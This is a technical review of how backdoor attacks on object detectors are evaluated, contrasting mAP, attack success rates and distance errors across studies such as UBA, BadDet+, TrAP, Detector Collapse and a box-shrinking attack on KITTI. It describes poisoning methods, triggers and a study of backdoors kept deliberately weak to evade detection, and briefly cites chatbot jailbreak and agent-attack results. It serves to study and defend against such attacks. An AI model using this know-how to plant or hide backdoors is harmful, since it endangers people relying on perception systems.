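
The researchers attribute the duplicates partly to how detectors match predicted boxes to objects during training. FCOS and Faster R-CNN can match several boxes to one object, and the detector may learn the false class for some of these boxes while keeping the original class for others. YOLOv5 and the transformer-based DINO match one box to each object, which concentrates the training on that box.

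This fits the YOLOv5 results, where the older attack does better on both measures, but it does not fully explain the DINO results. On COCO, DINO kept the correct label on 58.34% of objects under the older attack, more than Faster R-CNN did.

### Why a fall in mAP is weak evidence of disappearance

The original study of UBA measured success by the fall in mAP and AP against the true labels, and did not report an ASR. It put a white patch on every object in the test images. For the backdoored Faster R-CNN, mAP fell from 36.9% on ordinary images to 10.6% on triggered ones.

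The researchers also tested a Faster R-CNN without a backdoor on the same triggered images. Its mAP fell only from 37.4% to 35.2%, so the patches alone explain about two points of the loss. The backdoor therefore caused most of the loss, but not necessarily by making the detector miss objects, because extra boxes, badly placed boxes and confusion between classes also lower mAP.

The score is only loosely connected to the number of missing objects. In a small example, a test image contains four cars, and without a trigger the detector finds all of them with a confidence of 0.9 and makes no false detections. The table shows how various effects of a trigger would change AP for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

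| Effect of the trigger | Cars reported with confidence above 0.5 | AP |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 4 | 1.00 |
| Two cars lose their boxes | 2 | 0.50 |
| One false "car" box, with higher confidence, appears next to each car | 4 | 0.50 |
| Ten such boxes appear next to each car | 4 | 0.09 |
| Each box, 100 pixels wide, moves 40 pixels sideways | 4, all misplaced | 0.00 |
| The confidence of every box falls to 0.3 | 0 | 1.00 |

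In the third case, the four false boxes rank above the four correct ones. Precision is only 4/8 by the time the detector has found every car, so AP is 0.50, the same as if half of the cars had vanished. With ten false boxes per car, precision reaches only 4/44. The detector then performs very badly, but it still detects an object that the attacker wanted to hide.

AP depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their absolute values. If every score falls equally to below 0.5 and no false box outranks the correct ones, AP stays at 1.00, but an application with a threshold of 0.5 would detect no cars.

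*BadDet+* found the same kind of mismatch in real detectors. It tested UBA and its own disappearance attack on COCO, measuring both poisoned mAP against the true labels and an ASR that counts each object separately.

| Detector | Attack | Poisoned mAP | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | UBA | 3.75% | 44.35% |
| FCOS | UBA | 4.89% | 28.65% |
| DINO | UBA | 0.19% | 97.88% |
| Faster R-CNN | BadDet+ | 0.07% | 98.46% |
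| FCOS | BadDet+ | 0.26% | 96.95% |
| DINO | BadDet+ | 0.86% | 97.59% |

With UBA on FCOS, more than 70% of the objects remained detectable, although mAP alone makes all of these attacks look highly effective. BadDet+ reports duplicate detections and phantom boxes near the targets. It suggests that they may come from the altered training data, in which UBA sets the width and height of triggered objects' boxes to zero instead of deleting the boxes.

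The paper makes the same criticism of the disappearance attack in *BadDet*, but the criticism is less fair there. Chan and colleagues report an ASR for that attack based on the number of boxes that vanish, as well as AP and mAP.

### A perfect ASR without a working trigger

Raj and Arora's tests show that a perfect disappearance ASR can mean very little. They planted backdoors in Grounding DINO, which detects objects from text prompts, by tuning only its text inputs, only its image inputs, or both. Their own attack, TrAP, tunes both.

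They tested the three methods on six small image collections. In each, the attack was meant to hide one class, such as buses or jellyfish. ASR was 1.00 in 17 of the 18 combinations of method and collection, and 0.90 in the other.

These figures were almost uninformative for the method that tuned only the text. The trigger left AP unchanged at 78.57% for buses on the vehicle images and at 47.47% on lobsters. On mushrooms, AP for the target class rose from 61.73% to 78.93% with the trigger, but that collection has only five validation images.

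Raj and Arora therefore call ASR alone insufficient for disappearance attacks. One of their tests on GLIP, another detector of the same kind, is a clear case of the indiscriminate suppression they warn about. Before tuning of the image inputs, AP for cars in drone photographs was 24.8%. After tuning, it was 0.1% both with and without the trigger, while ASR was again 1.00.

The bus result needs a slightly different explanation, because an AP of 78.57% means the detector still found buses. Their ASR considers only boxes with confidence above 0.5, whereas AP also includes less confident ones. The detector probably gave buses scores below 0.5 in both conditions but still ranked them sensibly, as in the last row of the car example. If so, an application with a lower threshold would detect the buses normally, with or without the trigger.

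For this reason, Raj and Arora count a disappearance attack as successful only if it meets two conditions:

- AP for the target class, measured against the true labels, falls by at least 50% when the trigger is present.
- AP for that class on ordinary images is higher than it was before tuning.

By this standard, tuning only the text succeeded on none of the six collections, tuning only the images succeeded on four, and TrAP succeeded on five. TrAP failed on the drone photographs, where ASR was 0.90 but AP for cars fell only from 39.80% to 35.15%.

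The comparison with ordinary images is the more important improvement, because it separates the effect of the trigger from a general weakness of the detector. The cut-offs are harder to defend. When TrAP attacked GLIP on the vehicle images, AP for buses fell from 71.7% to zero, but the attack still counts as a failure because 71.7% is below the 72.3% measured before tuning. The first condition also relies on AP, so a large number of false boxes could satisfy it even if no objects were hidden.

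For misclassification, they instead require an ASR above 0.5 and a clean mAP higher than before tuning. They set no condition on poisoned mAP, so attacks that leave the correct labels in place can meet the standard. On the mushroom images, TrAP had an ASR of 1.00, but mAP against the true labels fell only from 90.2% to 82.3%.

That collection has two classes, and only objects outside the target class received triggers. Even if the target class had a perfect score, the other class must have had an AP of at least about 65% for the mean to reach 82.3%. The detector therefore still labeled many of the triggered mushrooms correctly, although some of those labels may have had low confidence.

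### Damage that ASR leaves out

ASR can also be low when the trigger does considerable damage, because it counts only the error that the attacker wanted. As one defence, Raj and Arora reworded the text prompt. Their misclassification attack on the vehicle images was meant to make the detector label other vehicles as buses, and it depended on the word "Bus". Changing the prompt to "A Bus" reduced ASR from 0.79 to 0.04, which suggests that the defence almost eliminated the backdoor.

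With the new prompt, the detector's mAP against the true labels was 62.9% on ordinary images and 29.4% on triggered ones. It no longer called the triggered vehicles buses, but it still failed to detect many of them correctly.

The patches probably did not cause this by covering the vehicles, since each was only a tenth of the width and height of the object's box. Patches of the same size also left mAP unchanged at 61.4% in an attack that tuned only the text inputs and failed almost completely.

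Chan and colleagues found a similar result when they trained a backdoored Faster R-CNN on COCO and then trained it further on clean PASCAL VOC images. The ASR for regional misclassification was then only 18.1%, but mAP fell from 72.5% on ordinary images to 41.8% on triggered ones. Part of this drop may come from their larger patches, which can cover much of a small object.

A third case is Morph, an earlier attack that *BadDet+* includes for comparison. On street images with digitally added triggers, Morph's misclassification attack on DINO had an ASR of 22.32% and a TDR of 41.74%. These add up to 64%, so at least 36% of the signs had neither the attacker's label nor the correct one. DINO may have missed some of these signs anyway. Any of these errors could matter for a car approaching a stop sign, but ASR counts them all as failed attacks.

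A fall in ASR can also be misleading if the defence harms the detector itself. Raj and Arora tried blacking out random parts of each image as a defence. With half of the image missing, ASR fell by about a fifth, from 0.79 to 0.63, while clean mAP fell by about a third, from 64.9% to 43.9%.

### Attacks on every detection at once

Some attackers may not want any particular error. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Detector Collapse*, built backdoors that make the whole detector useless whenever a trigger appears anywhere in the image. Their definition of success does not count cases. It uses the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the number that training tries to minimise, which grows as the output moves away from the true labels. For a detector $F$, images $x$ with true labels $y$ and a function $G$ that adds the trigger, the attack must satisfy

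$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(F(G(x)),y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(F(x),y)] + \alpha, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(F(x),y)] \;\le\; \beta$$

The average loss has to rise by at least $\alpha$ when the trigger is present and stay below $\beta$ on ordinary images. The experiments use mAP to measure both effects. This metric suits the aim because missed objects, false boxes and wrong classes can all lower it.

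One version of the attack, SPONGE, floods the output with false boxes, and the other, BLINDING, makes the detector treat every object as background. The table shows mAP for Faster R-CNN on COCO, averaged over the ten IoU thresholds and measured against the true labels.

| Detector | Ordinary images | Triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 37.4% | 33.2% |
| SPONGE | 35.8% | 0.4% |
| BLINDING | 36.0% | 6.6% |

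Both attacks achieve their purpose and reduce mAP to below 10%, but mAP alone doesn't show that they cause opposite failures. A car with the SPONGE backdoor would detect obstacles everywhere and might brake for no reason, while one with the BLINDING backdoor might drive into something it had not detected.

SPONGE also slows the detector, which mAP does not measure. Detectors normally compare overlapping boxes and discard the duplicates, and this step takes much longer when there are many more boxes. On a fast graphics card, YOLOv5 took 5.1 milliseconds per image without the backdoor and 114.3 milliseconds with SPONGE active. At fewer than nine images per second, it would be too slow for many live systems even if every box were correct.

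A success rate can also be defined for this kind of attack, but it is less informative. Liu and colleagues define one for what they call global disappearance, counting an image as a success only if the detector finds none of its objects. If a trigger hides 19 of 20 objects, the image counts as a failure, even though mAP would fall sharply.

Poisoned mAP is a poor way to rank attacks with narrower aims. Zhang and colleagues compare their methods with object generation and report that it leaves Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 17.0% on triggered COCO images. They describe the attack's performance as inferior because its errors are local. But an attacker who wants one phantom person to appear on a motorway doesn't need to disrupt the rest of the image, and might prefer not to.

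## What a success rate implies about the size of an error

An attack success rate (ASR) can put limits on the average size of the errors, although it does not give the size of any one error. How useful these limits are depends on what the researchers counted as a success.

### Splitting the average error

Suppose that software turns a detector's output into a distance, and that a test measures the error of this distance in every triggered case. If the attack succeeds in a share $p$ of the cases, the average error is

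$$E = p\,E_s + (1-p)\,E_f$$

where $E_s$ is the average error among successes and $E_f$ the average among failures. The equation holds for any attack and any success criterion. ASR supplies $p$ and leaves the other two quantities open.

An attack with a lower ASR can cause a larger average error. Suppose one attack succeeds 95% of the time, and each success causes a distance error of 0.6 metres. If failed attempts cause no error, its average error is 0.57 metres. An attack that succeeds only 20% of the time but causes an error of 10 metres has an average error of 2 metres, about three and a half times as large.

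In practice failed attempts have some error too, because distance estimates are never perfect. Let $E_0$ be the average error without a trigger, and suppose that failures have this same error. The trigger then adds

$$E - E_0 = p\,(E_s - E_0)$$

With an ordinary error of 0.5 metres, the first attack adds about 0.1 metres and the second adds 1.9 metres, 20 times as much.

ASR also has a much narrower range than the size of the error. The highest rate in *BadDet* is about twice the lowest, whereas distance errors can range from centimetres to tens of metres.

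An attack with a lower average error can still do more harm. If a parking system keeps a margin of 0.5 metres, an error of 0.6 metres in the wrong direction is enough to cause a collision. The first attack then causes collisions in 95% of cases and the second in 20%. With a margin of 2 metres, the first attack causes none, while the second still causes them in 20% of cases.

### When success means a large enough error

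One way to define success for a measured quantity is to choose a threshold and count every error at or above it. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), a study of AI systems that answer questions from databases, does something similar for attacks that waste computing resources. An attack succeeds if a request takes more than five times as long as an ordinary request, or uses more than five times as many units of text. A request that takes six times as long counts the same as one that takes 600 times as long. The researchers also varied the threshold to see how the success rate changed.

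With a threshold $t$, every success contributes at least $t$ to the total and no failure contributes less than zero, so

$$E \ge p\,t$$

An ASR of 90% at a threshold of 1 metre therefore guarantees an average error of at least 0.9 metres. It sets no upper limit, because a success could be an error of 1 metre or 100 metres. An upper limit exists only if the error itself has a maximum $M$, for example because the software rejects implausible distances. Then

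$$E \le p\,M + (1-p)\,t$$

If $M$ is 50 metres, the average error in the example lies somewhere between 0.9 and 45.1 metres.

Reporting ASR at several thresholds narrows this range considerably. If $\text{ASR}(t)$ is the share of triggered cases with an error of at least $t$, the average error is the area under that curve:

$$E = \int_0^\infty \text{ASR}(t)\,dt$$

Suppose the success rate is 90% at a threshold of 1 metre, 60% at 2 metres and 20% at 5 metres. The curve never rises as the threshold increases, so the area under it is at least 1 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.1 metres. With the same maximum of 50 metres, the area is at most 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.6 + 45 × 0.2 = 12.7 metres. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 20% of cases with errors above 5 metres.

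### When success means reaching a target

An attacker may instead want a particular wrong value. *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression* (Li, Kesidis and colleagues, 2021) plants a backdoor in a neural network that estimates the price of a financial option. The trigger is a combination of market conditions, and the attacker wants the network to output 1.5 times the correct price. An estimate between 1.4 and 1.6 times the correct price counts as a success, so every success overstates the correct price by 40% to 60%.

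In general, if the target lies a distance $D$ from the truth and success means landing within $d$ of it, then

$$D - d \;\le\; E_s \;\le\; D + d$$

The attacker's choice of target therefore determines the size of the error, and ASR measures only how often that error occurs. In the box-shrinking attack of Shahzad and colleagues, the chosen amount of shrinkage likewise largely determines how far off the distance estimate is.

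In one experiment, the option-pricing attack had an ASR of 96.54%, so the average error was at least 0.9654 × 40% = 38.6% of the correct price. Li and colleagues also report squared errors for this network, whose square roots average 4.65 price units in triggered cases and 0.18 in ordinary ones. Part of that gap may arise because options in the triggered region cost more.

The lower limit is useful only if the target differs from the correct value by much more than the tolerance. Li and colleagues point out that a practical attack may not need to inflate prices by as much as 50%. If the target were 1.1 times the correct price and the tolerance stayed the same, any estimate from 1.0 to 1.2 times the correct price would count as a success, so a perfectly accurate network could have an ASR of 100%.

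Treating failures as ordinary errors would misjudge the damage in another of their experiments. The ASR was 84.94%, but the network overpriced all 10,000 triggered test cases. The 15% that counted as failures were overpriced by less than 40% or more than 60%, which put them outside the success range. A network without a backdoor overpriced 52.57% of the same cases, about what chance would produce, and only 0.42% of its estimates fell in the success range.

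### When success means a changed label

The seriousness of a wrong label depends on which classes the detector confuses, since the error has no size in metres. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) assigns each confusion between traffic signs to one of three levels. Reading a pedestrian crossing sign as a school crossing sign is level 0, because it is unlikely to create danger. Reading a speed limit of 30 as 80 is level 2, because it may cause a serious accident. The three levels score 0, 1 and 10 points.

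With these scores, an attack that makes the detector label pedestrian crossing signs as school crossing signs 95% of the time has an average severity of zero, while one that makes it read a speed limit of 30 as 80 only 10% of the time has an average severity of 1.

To compare whole systems, the paper multiplies the probability of each confusion by its score and adds up the results:

$$\text{Risk} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} P_{ij}\,S_{ij}$$

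Here $P_{ij}$ is the share of test images in which sign $i$ is read as sign $j$, and $S_{ij}$ is the score for that confusion. The researchers tested several ways of combining three classifiers on 6,315 images. One method was right 98.50% of the time and made 13 serious and 42 minor errors, which gives a risk of 0.027. Another was right 98.40% of the time but made 11 serious and 24 minor errors, which gives a risk of 0.021. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they show how a system can make more mistakes overall and still have a lower risk score.

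Severity scores depend on judgement. The same severity table puts a stop sign read as a danger sign at level 0, which is hard to defend for a busy junction. *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (2023) bases its costs on estimates of fines and vehicle damage, and treats them as values for each user to set. Two studies could therefore assign very different severities to the same attack with the same ASR.

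Disappearance and generation attacks raise a similar problem. A missing car has no distance error, and the harm depends on where the car was and whether the vehicle needed to react to it.

### Errors that must last for several frames

A driving system rarely acts on a single camera frame. Tracking software links detections of the same object over time and keeps the object for a while after the detector loses it. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a common setting in which the software drops an object only after 60 missed frames, or two seconds of video.

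For a simpler case, suppose a tracker drops an object after 10 consecutive misses and a backdoor hides the object in 95% of frames. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of a miss in all of 10 given frames is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If the frames are fully correlated, the trigger works in all 10 or in none, and the chance is 95%.

An object usually stays in view for longer than 10 frames, which gives the attack more chances to produce a long enough run. The table shows the probabilities, assuming that frames are independent. At 30 frames per second, the last column covers one second of video.

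| Success rate per frame | Misses in all of 10 given frames | At least one run of 10 misses in 30 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% | 49% |
| 95% | 60% | 98% |

With full correlation, both right-hand columns would equal the rate per frame. The chance of losing the object within a second would rise from 1% to 50% for the weakest attack and fall from 98% to 95% for the strongest. The assumption about correlation therefore matters most for attacks with a moderate ASR.

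A detector's errors in successive frames are likely to be correlated. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) argues that errors persist because the object and its surroundings change little from one frame to the next. It gives the example of a car that a detector misses for three frames. A tracker that models misses as independent, each with a probability of 5%, lowers its estimate of the probability that the car exists from 99.9% to 11%. A tracker that models misses as persistent lowers it only to 87.5%. The damage from a short run of misses therefore depends partly on the tracker's assumptions.

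A trigger attached to a car also stays there from frame to frame, and the properties that make it work or fail, such as its size and material, may stay the same too. Changes in distance, angle and light reduce the correlation between frames, so real cases probably lie between the two extremes.

Differences between objects have a similar effect. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of repeated attacks on chatbots, shows that the chance of succeeding $k$ times in a row is the average of $p^k$ over all cases, where $p$ is the success rate in each case, not the average rate raised to the power $k$. If a trigger works in 90% of frames for half of all cars and in every frame for the other half, the average rate is still 95%, but the chance that the detector misses a car in 10 frames in a row is 67% instead of 60%.

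Small changes in the rate per frame can also have large consequences. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) calculates how often ordinary misses by a laser-based detector could make a car hit a stopped vehicle. The tracker loses an object after nine consecutive misses, and about five more frames without braking create a hazard. The paper therefore calculates the probability of at least 14 misses in the 55 frames of an approach, assuming that misses are independent.

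For ordinary scenes, a cautious miss rate of 6.7% per frame gave a probability of about 1 in 87,000. For crowded scenes, a miss rate of 11.0% gave about 1 in 490. The miss rate was less than twice as high in crowded scenes, but the estimated probability was about 180 times as high.

Salay and colleagues acknowledge that misses are not independent for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. But they are cautious in counting 14 scattered misses as a hazard, since the tracker might compensate for them.

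*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) applies the same scheme to a camera detector but conservatively treats every missed frame as a crash. The estimated crash rate is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ in the earlier study. Much of the gap comes from leaving out the requirement for repeated misses, although the detectors and images also differ.

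Driving simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also suggest that collisions depend much more on how long each gap in detection lasts than on the share of frames missed. Raising the detection rate above about 75% did not prevent more collisions.

### When one success is enough

Other systems fail if the attack works even once, such as a door that opens whenever a camera recognises an authorised person. As with the ten objects in a crowded image, a trigger that works in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of working at least once in 10 independent attempts. The same trigger would almost never defeat a tracker that fails only after 10 independent misses in a row.

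*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a chatbot. The researchers sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an openly available language model. An automated judge found no successes when the model gave one response per request, but found at least one success for half of the requests when it gave 100 responses to each. The exact figure is uncertain because some of the responses were incoherent or off topic, and the researchers did not establish how accurate the judge was.

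The 89% figure is an upper estimate if some inputs are harder to attack than others. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) shows that calculating from the average rate then overstates how often repeated attempts succeed. If the trigger always works for one person in five and never for the rest, the average rate is 20%, and only 20% of people succeed however often they try. If it works 40% of the time for half of the people and never for the others, about 50% succeed at least once in 10 attempts.

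Variation between cases therefore makes long runs of successes more likely and a single success less likely than the average rate suggests.

### Why a low rate can still be dangerous

These calculations assume that the attacker cannot choose which inputs to attack. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) considers an attacker who can. ASR is an average over many triggered inputs, but this attacker needs only one that works. If a trigger succeeds on 2% of images and the attacker knows which ones, the ASR is 2%, but the attack on the real system may succeed every time. In the equation for the average error, $p$ then rises to nearly 1, and the attacker can also select the inputs with the largest errors.

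Riaz and Yu also argue that an attacker can deliberately keep a backdoor's ASR low to avoid detection, so ASR is not a fixed property of the backdoor. They tested four detection methods, all of which recognised backdoors with a high ASR but classified the low-ASR versions as clean. A low measured ASR may therefore mean that the attacker was trying to hide the backdoor.

The experiments covered only image classifiers and didn't test physical triggers or measure the consequences of an error. An attacker can also choose a working input much more easily when submitting a file than when placing an object beside a road, where they can't control the angle, distance or light. Still, the study shows that a low ASR alone is a poor reason to dismiss a backdoor.

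### What to report beside the rate

Readers need the distribution of errors among successful attacks to relate ASR to the size of an error. The average of that distribution is $E_s$, and the median and a few percentiles show whether that average is typical. If a study also reports the average error over all triggered cases, readers can calculate the average among failed attacks. For example, if the overall average is 2.4 metres, the ASR is 20% and successful attacks average 10 metres, then failed attacks average 0.5 metres.

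A few very large errors may cause most of the harm, so the upper tail of the distribution needs separate attention. Suppose one attack produces a 3-metre error every time it succeeds, while another produces a 1-metre error in 90% of its successes and a 21-metre error in the other 10%. Both average 3 metres. If a car can drive safely despite errors of up to 5 metres, only the second attack is dangerous.

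A defence can lower the ASR while the most harmful outcomes become more frequent. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) graded attacks on AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending email and sharing files, on a seven-level scale from no harm to a chain of increasingly harmful actions. One defence reduced the ASR against GPT-4o mini from 48% to 40%, but the number of cases in the two most harmful levels rose from one to three. Each condition had only 50 cases, so the increase may be due to chance.

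Measuring the tail of the error distribution well requires a large sample. If 1% of successful attacks cause a catastrophic error, a test with 100 successes has a 37% chance of including no catastrophic errors. Researchers should therefore report the number of successes along with the largest error or a high percentile.

Researchers can measure how much error the trigger adds by running the backdoored model on the same scenes with and without it. If the average error with the trigger is 3 metres, the trigger adds little when the system is already wrong by 2.8 metres on ordinary images, but it accounts for most of the error when the system is normally accurate to 10 centimetres. The direction of the error also matters because overestimating the distance to a car delays braking, while underestimating it may cause needless braking.

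## Shrunken boxes and distance estimates

Shahzad and colleagues trained 54 backdoored detectors to draw boxes that are too small around cars, then measured each detector's attack success rate (ASR) and the error in the resulting distance estimates. The average error rose with ASR, from about 2.6 metres for the detector with the lowest ASR to 5.5 metres for one of those with the highest. But the researchers had decided in advance that every shrunken box should add 5 metres to the distance estimate, which explains much of the pattern.

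### From the height of a box to a distance

A nearby car looks taller than a distant one, so software can estimate a car's distance from the height of its box. Shahzad and colleagues use the formula

$$d = \frac{k}{h} + c$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres, $h$ is the height of the box in pixels, and $k$ and $c$ are constants fitted to the training data.

Camera geometry gives the constants a physical meaning. *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that the distance to the centre of an upright vehicle is the camera's focal length times the vehicle's true height, divided by the box height, plus half the vehicle's extent along the line of sight. The first part corresponds to $k/h$ and the second to $c$. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a car 1.5 metres tall, $k$ is 1,050. For a car 4.5 metres long, seen from directly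 behind, $c$ is 2.25 metres. Without $c$, the formula gives the distance to the nearest part of the car instead of its centre.

To plant the backdoor, the researchers first use the formula to estimate a car's distance from its true box. They add 5 metres and calculate how tall the box would be at the new distance:

$$h_{\text{shrunk}} = \frac{k}{k/h + 5}$$

They reduce the width by the same percentage, so the box keeps its shape. The next table shows the effect for $k = 1000$ and $c = 0$. The other examples in this section use the same round numbers.

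| Distance | True box height | Shrunken box height | Height removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 100 pixels | 66.7 pixels | 33% |
| 20 m | 50 pixels | 40 pixels | 20% |
| 30 m | 33.3 pixels | 28.6 pixels | 14% |
| 50 m | 20 pixels | 18.2 pixels | 9% |

The same 5-metre error corresponds to shrinking the box by a third for a car 10 metres away, but by less than 2 pixels for a car 50 metres away. A positive $c$ would make the shrinkage somewhat larger at every distance.

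### The detectors and the distance model

Shahzad and colleagues used images from KITTI, a public collection of road scenes with measured distances. They trained each of six YOLO models, three sizes each of YOLOv9 and YOLOv10, once on clean data and once at each of nine poisoning ratios, which gave 6 clean detectors and 54 backdoored ones. The trigger was a picture of a Pokéball in the middle of the car, 40% as tall as the box.

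A car could receive a trigger only if it was between 10 and 60 metres away, entirely in the picture, and at most partly hidden by other objects. The test set of 782 images contained 1,701 such cars, and all of them carried triggers, whatever the poisoning ratio during training.

The height formula is much more accurate within the limits on distance and truncation. Its average error on the test images was 1.69 metres for cars that met both limits and 3.04 metres for the unfiltered data. Because of these limits, the results do not cover cars closer than 10 metres or cars partly outside the picture.

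The distance estimates come from a separate neural network, which Shahzad, Hanif and Shafique (2024) introduced in *DECADE*. It uses the object's class and the height, width, diagonal and position of its box. A second small network uses the part of the image inside the box to estimate which way the object is facing. This helps because a car seen from the side has a wider box than one seen from behind at the same distance.

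In the paper that introduced DECADE, Shahzad and colleagues reported a mean absolute error (MAE) of 1.36 metres with the annotated boxes and 1.62 metres with boxes from a YOLOv8 detector. Even small errors in ordinary boxes therefore add to the distance error.

DECADE does not use the height formula, so a box designed to add 5 metres may add more or less. In one demonstration, a box with 34% less area put DECADE's estimate almost 8 metres from the true distance. The Pokéball is also inside the part of the image that the second network processes, so it might change the estimated orientation, and with it the distance, even if the box did not shrink. The experiments do not separate these two effects.

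### What ASR@X counts

A box can shrink by part of the planned amount, so the researchers had to choose how much shrinkage counts as success. They call this choice the similarity threshold, $X$. For a predicted box of height $h_{\text{pred}}$, the attack succeeds if

$$h_{\text{pred}} < h_{\text{shrunk}} + (1-X)(h - h_{\text{shrunk}})$$

At $X = 0.5$, the predicted height must be closer to the shrunken height than to the true one. At $X = 0.9$, the box must have lost more than 90% of the planned amount. The success rate at a given threshold is

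$$\text{ASR@}X = \frac{\text{matched boxes that meet the condition}}{\text{all matched boxes}}$$

A box counts as a match if its IoU with the attacker's shrunken label is at least 0.6. Most of the published rates use the loosest threshold, $X = 0.5$.

At this threshold, a success can have an error much smaller than 5 metres. For the car at 10 metres, the box should shrink from 100 to 66.7 pixels. A box of 83.3 pixels is halfway between those sizes and corresponds to a distance of 12 metres. A slightly smaller box counts as a success, so an error of 2 metres is enough. The table gives the smallest error that counts as a success at three distances, assuming the formula determines the distance.

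| Distance | Smallest error at $X$ = 0.5 | At $X$ = 0.75 | At $X$ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 2.0 m | 3.3 m | 4.6 m |
| 20 m | 2.2 m | 3.5 m | 4.7 m |
| 50 m | 2.4 m | 3.7 m | 4.7 m |

The condition sets no lower limit on the height of the predicted box, so a box that shrinks too far also counts as a success. Only the matching rule limits how far it can shrink. If the predicted box has the same centre and shape as the shrunken label, it can be up to 23% shorter than the label before its IoU falls below 0.6. At 10 metres, the distance error in a successful attack could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 9.4 metres.

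The matching rule also removes some failed attacks from the count. When two boxes have the same centre and shape, their IoU is the square of the ratio of their heights. For cars closer than about 17 metres, a box that has not shrunk at all has an IoU of less than 0.6 with the shrunken label, so it is not matched or counted.

Suppose 100 cars are 12 metres away, and the trigger shrinks 60 boxes fully and leaves 40 unchanged. The unchanged boxes have an IoU of 0.50 with their shrunken labels, which is too low to match, so only the other 60 are matched and ASR is 100%. At 40 metres, the unchanged boxes have an IoU of 0.79, so all 100 are matched and ASR is 60%. The published rates may therefore be too high for nearby cars, where a late warning is most serious.

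**Successes without a backdoor.** For distant cars, ordinary inaccuracy can look like a successful attack. At 50 metres, where the true height is 20 pixels, a box counts as a success at $X = 0.5$ once it is 0.9 pixels too short. *GUPNet++* (2023), a paper on estimating depth from single images, reports an average height error of 3.1 pixels for cars in KITTI. That figure covers cars at all distances and a different detector, and errors on small boxes are probably smaller. But even if a clean detector's errors were centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, 18% of its boxes at 50 metres would count as successes, or 32% with a standard deviation of 2 pixels.

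Shahzad and colleagues report no ASR for their six clean detectors, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Distance errors at three success rates

On images without triggers, the backdoored detectors had distance errors close to those of the clean detectors, so checking distances on ordinary images would not have revealed the backdoor. When triggers were present, the errors increased with the attack success rate (ASR). The paper reports ASR and distance error for three detectors.

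| Detector | Poisoning ratio | ASR at $X$ = 0.5 | MAE of the clean version | MAE with triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10n | 1% | about 32% | 1.71 m | 2.56 m |
| YOLOv9t | 1% | 63.2% | 1.69 m | 3.63 m |
| YOLOv9m | 50% | 97.2% | 1.62 m | 5.5 m |

The first rate appears as 31.3% in one passage of the paper and 31.8% in another. The calculations below use 31.8%.

These figures make it possible to estimate the average error among successful attacks, which the paper does not report. If failed attacks have the same average error as the clean version, the MAE with triggers is a weighted average of the two groups. For YOLOv9t, the average error among successes is then

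$$E_s = \frac{3.63 - 0.368 \times 1.69}{0.632} \approx 4.8 \text{ metres}$$

The same calculation gives 4.4 metres for YOLOv10n and 5.6 metres for YOLOv9m. Successful attacks had similar errors in all three detectors, within about 0.6 metres of the planned 5 metres. Most of the difference in MAE between the detectors comes from how often the attack worked.

The estimate for successful attacks is least certain where ASR is low, because it depends heavily on the average error of the failed attacks. A box that shrinks by 40% of the planned amount counts as a failure but still adds almost 2 metres of error. If failures averaged 2.2 metres instead of about 1.7, the estimate for successes would fall from 4.4 to 3.3 metres for YOLOv10n, and from 4.8 to 4.5 for YOLOv9t. It would hardly change for YOLOv9m, because fewer than 3% of the attacks on that model failed.

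The calculation also assumes that ASR and MAE cover the same cars. ASR includes only boxes matched to the shrunken labels. Shahzad and colleagues describe the MAE as covering the 1,701 test cars, but do not explain how they handle cars that the detector misses or boxes that match nothing. A car with no box has no distance estimate, so neither measure would capture the most dangerous result, a missed car.

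The YOLOv10n case is also consistent with a weaker attack than its ASR suggests. Triggers raised the model's MAE by 0.85 metres. The MAE would have risen by the same amount if 26% of the cars had moved to an error of 5 metres and the rest had kept their ordinary error. The remaining successes, about 6% of cars, could then be due to the ordinary inaccuracy described above.

### Why 5 metres keeps appearing

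Shahzad and colleagues conclude that an ASR of 95% or more comes with an MAE of at least 5 metres. They expected an MAE of about this size before running the experiment because the labels had a 5-metre offset built in.

The offset and the ordinary error partly cancel, so the MAE is less than their sum of 6.7 metres. Suppose DECADE normally overestimates half of the distances by 1.7 metres and underestimates the other half by 1.7 metres. Adding 5 metres to every estimate gives errors of 6.7 and 3.3 metres, which average 5. If the ordinary errors average zero, the MAE after the shift can't be less than the shift.

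The results at the recommended poisoning ratios fit this account. The researchers advise attackers to alter between 10% and 20% of the eligible cars, and report that this produces an MAE of 5 metres for three of the six models. The other three fell just short, with YOLOv9s at 4.94 metres, YOLOv10n at 4.98 and YOLOv10m at 4.87. They contradict the 95% rule only if their ASR was 95% or higher.

Among the detectors with the highest ASRs, a higher ASR did not always mean a larger error. YOLOv9m at a poisoning ratio of 50% had the largest MAE but only the second-highest ASR. With 1,701 test cars, an ASR of 97.2% has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, so the order of the highest ASRs may be due to chance. The researchers also trained only one detector for each combination of model and poisoning ratio, so their results do not show how much the figures would change with repeated training.

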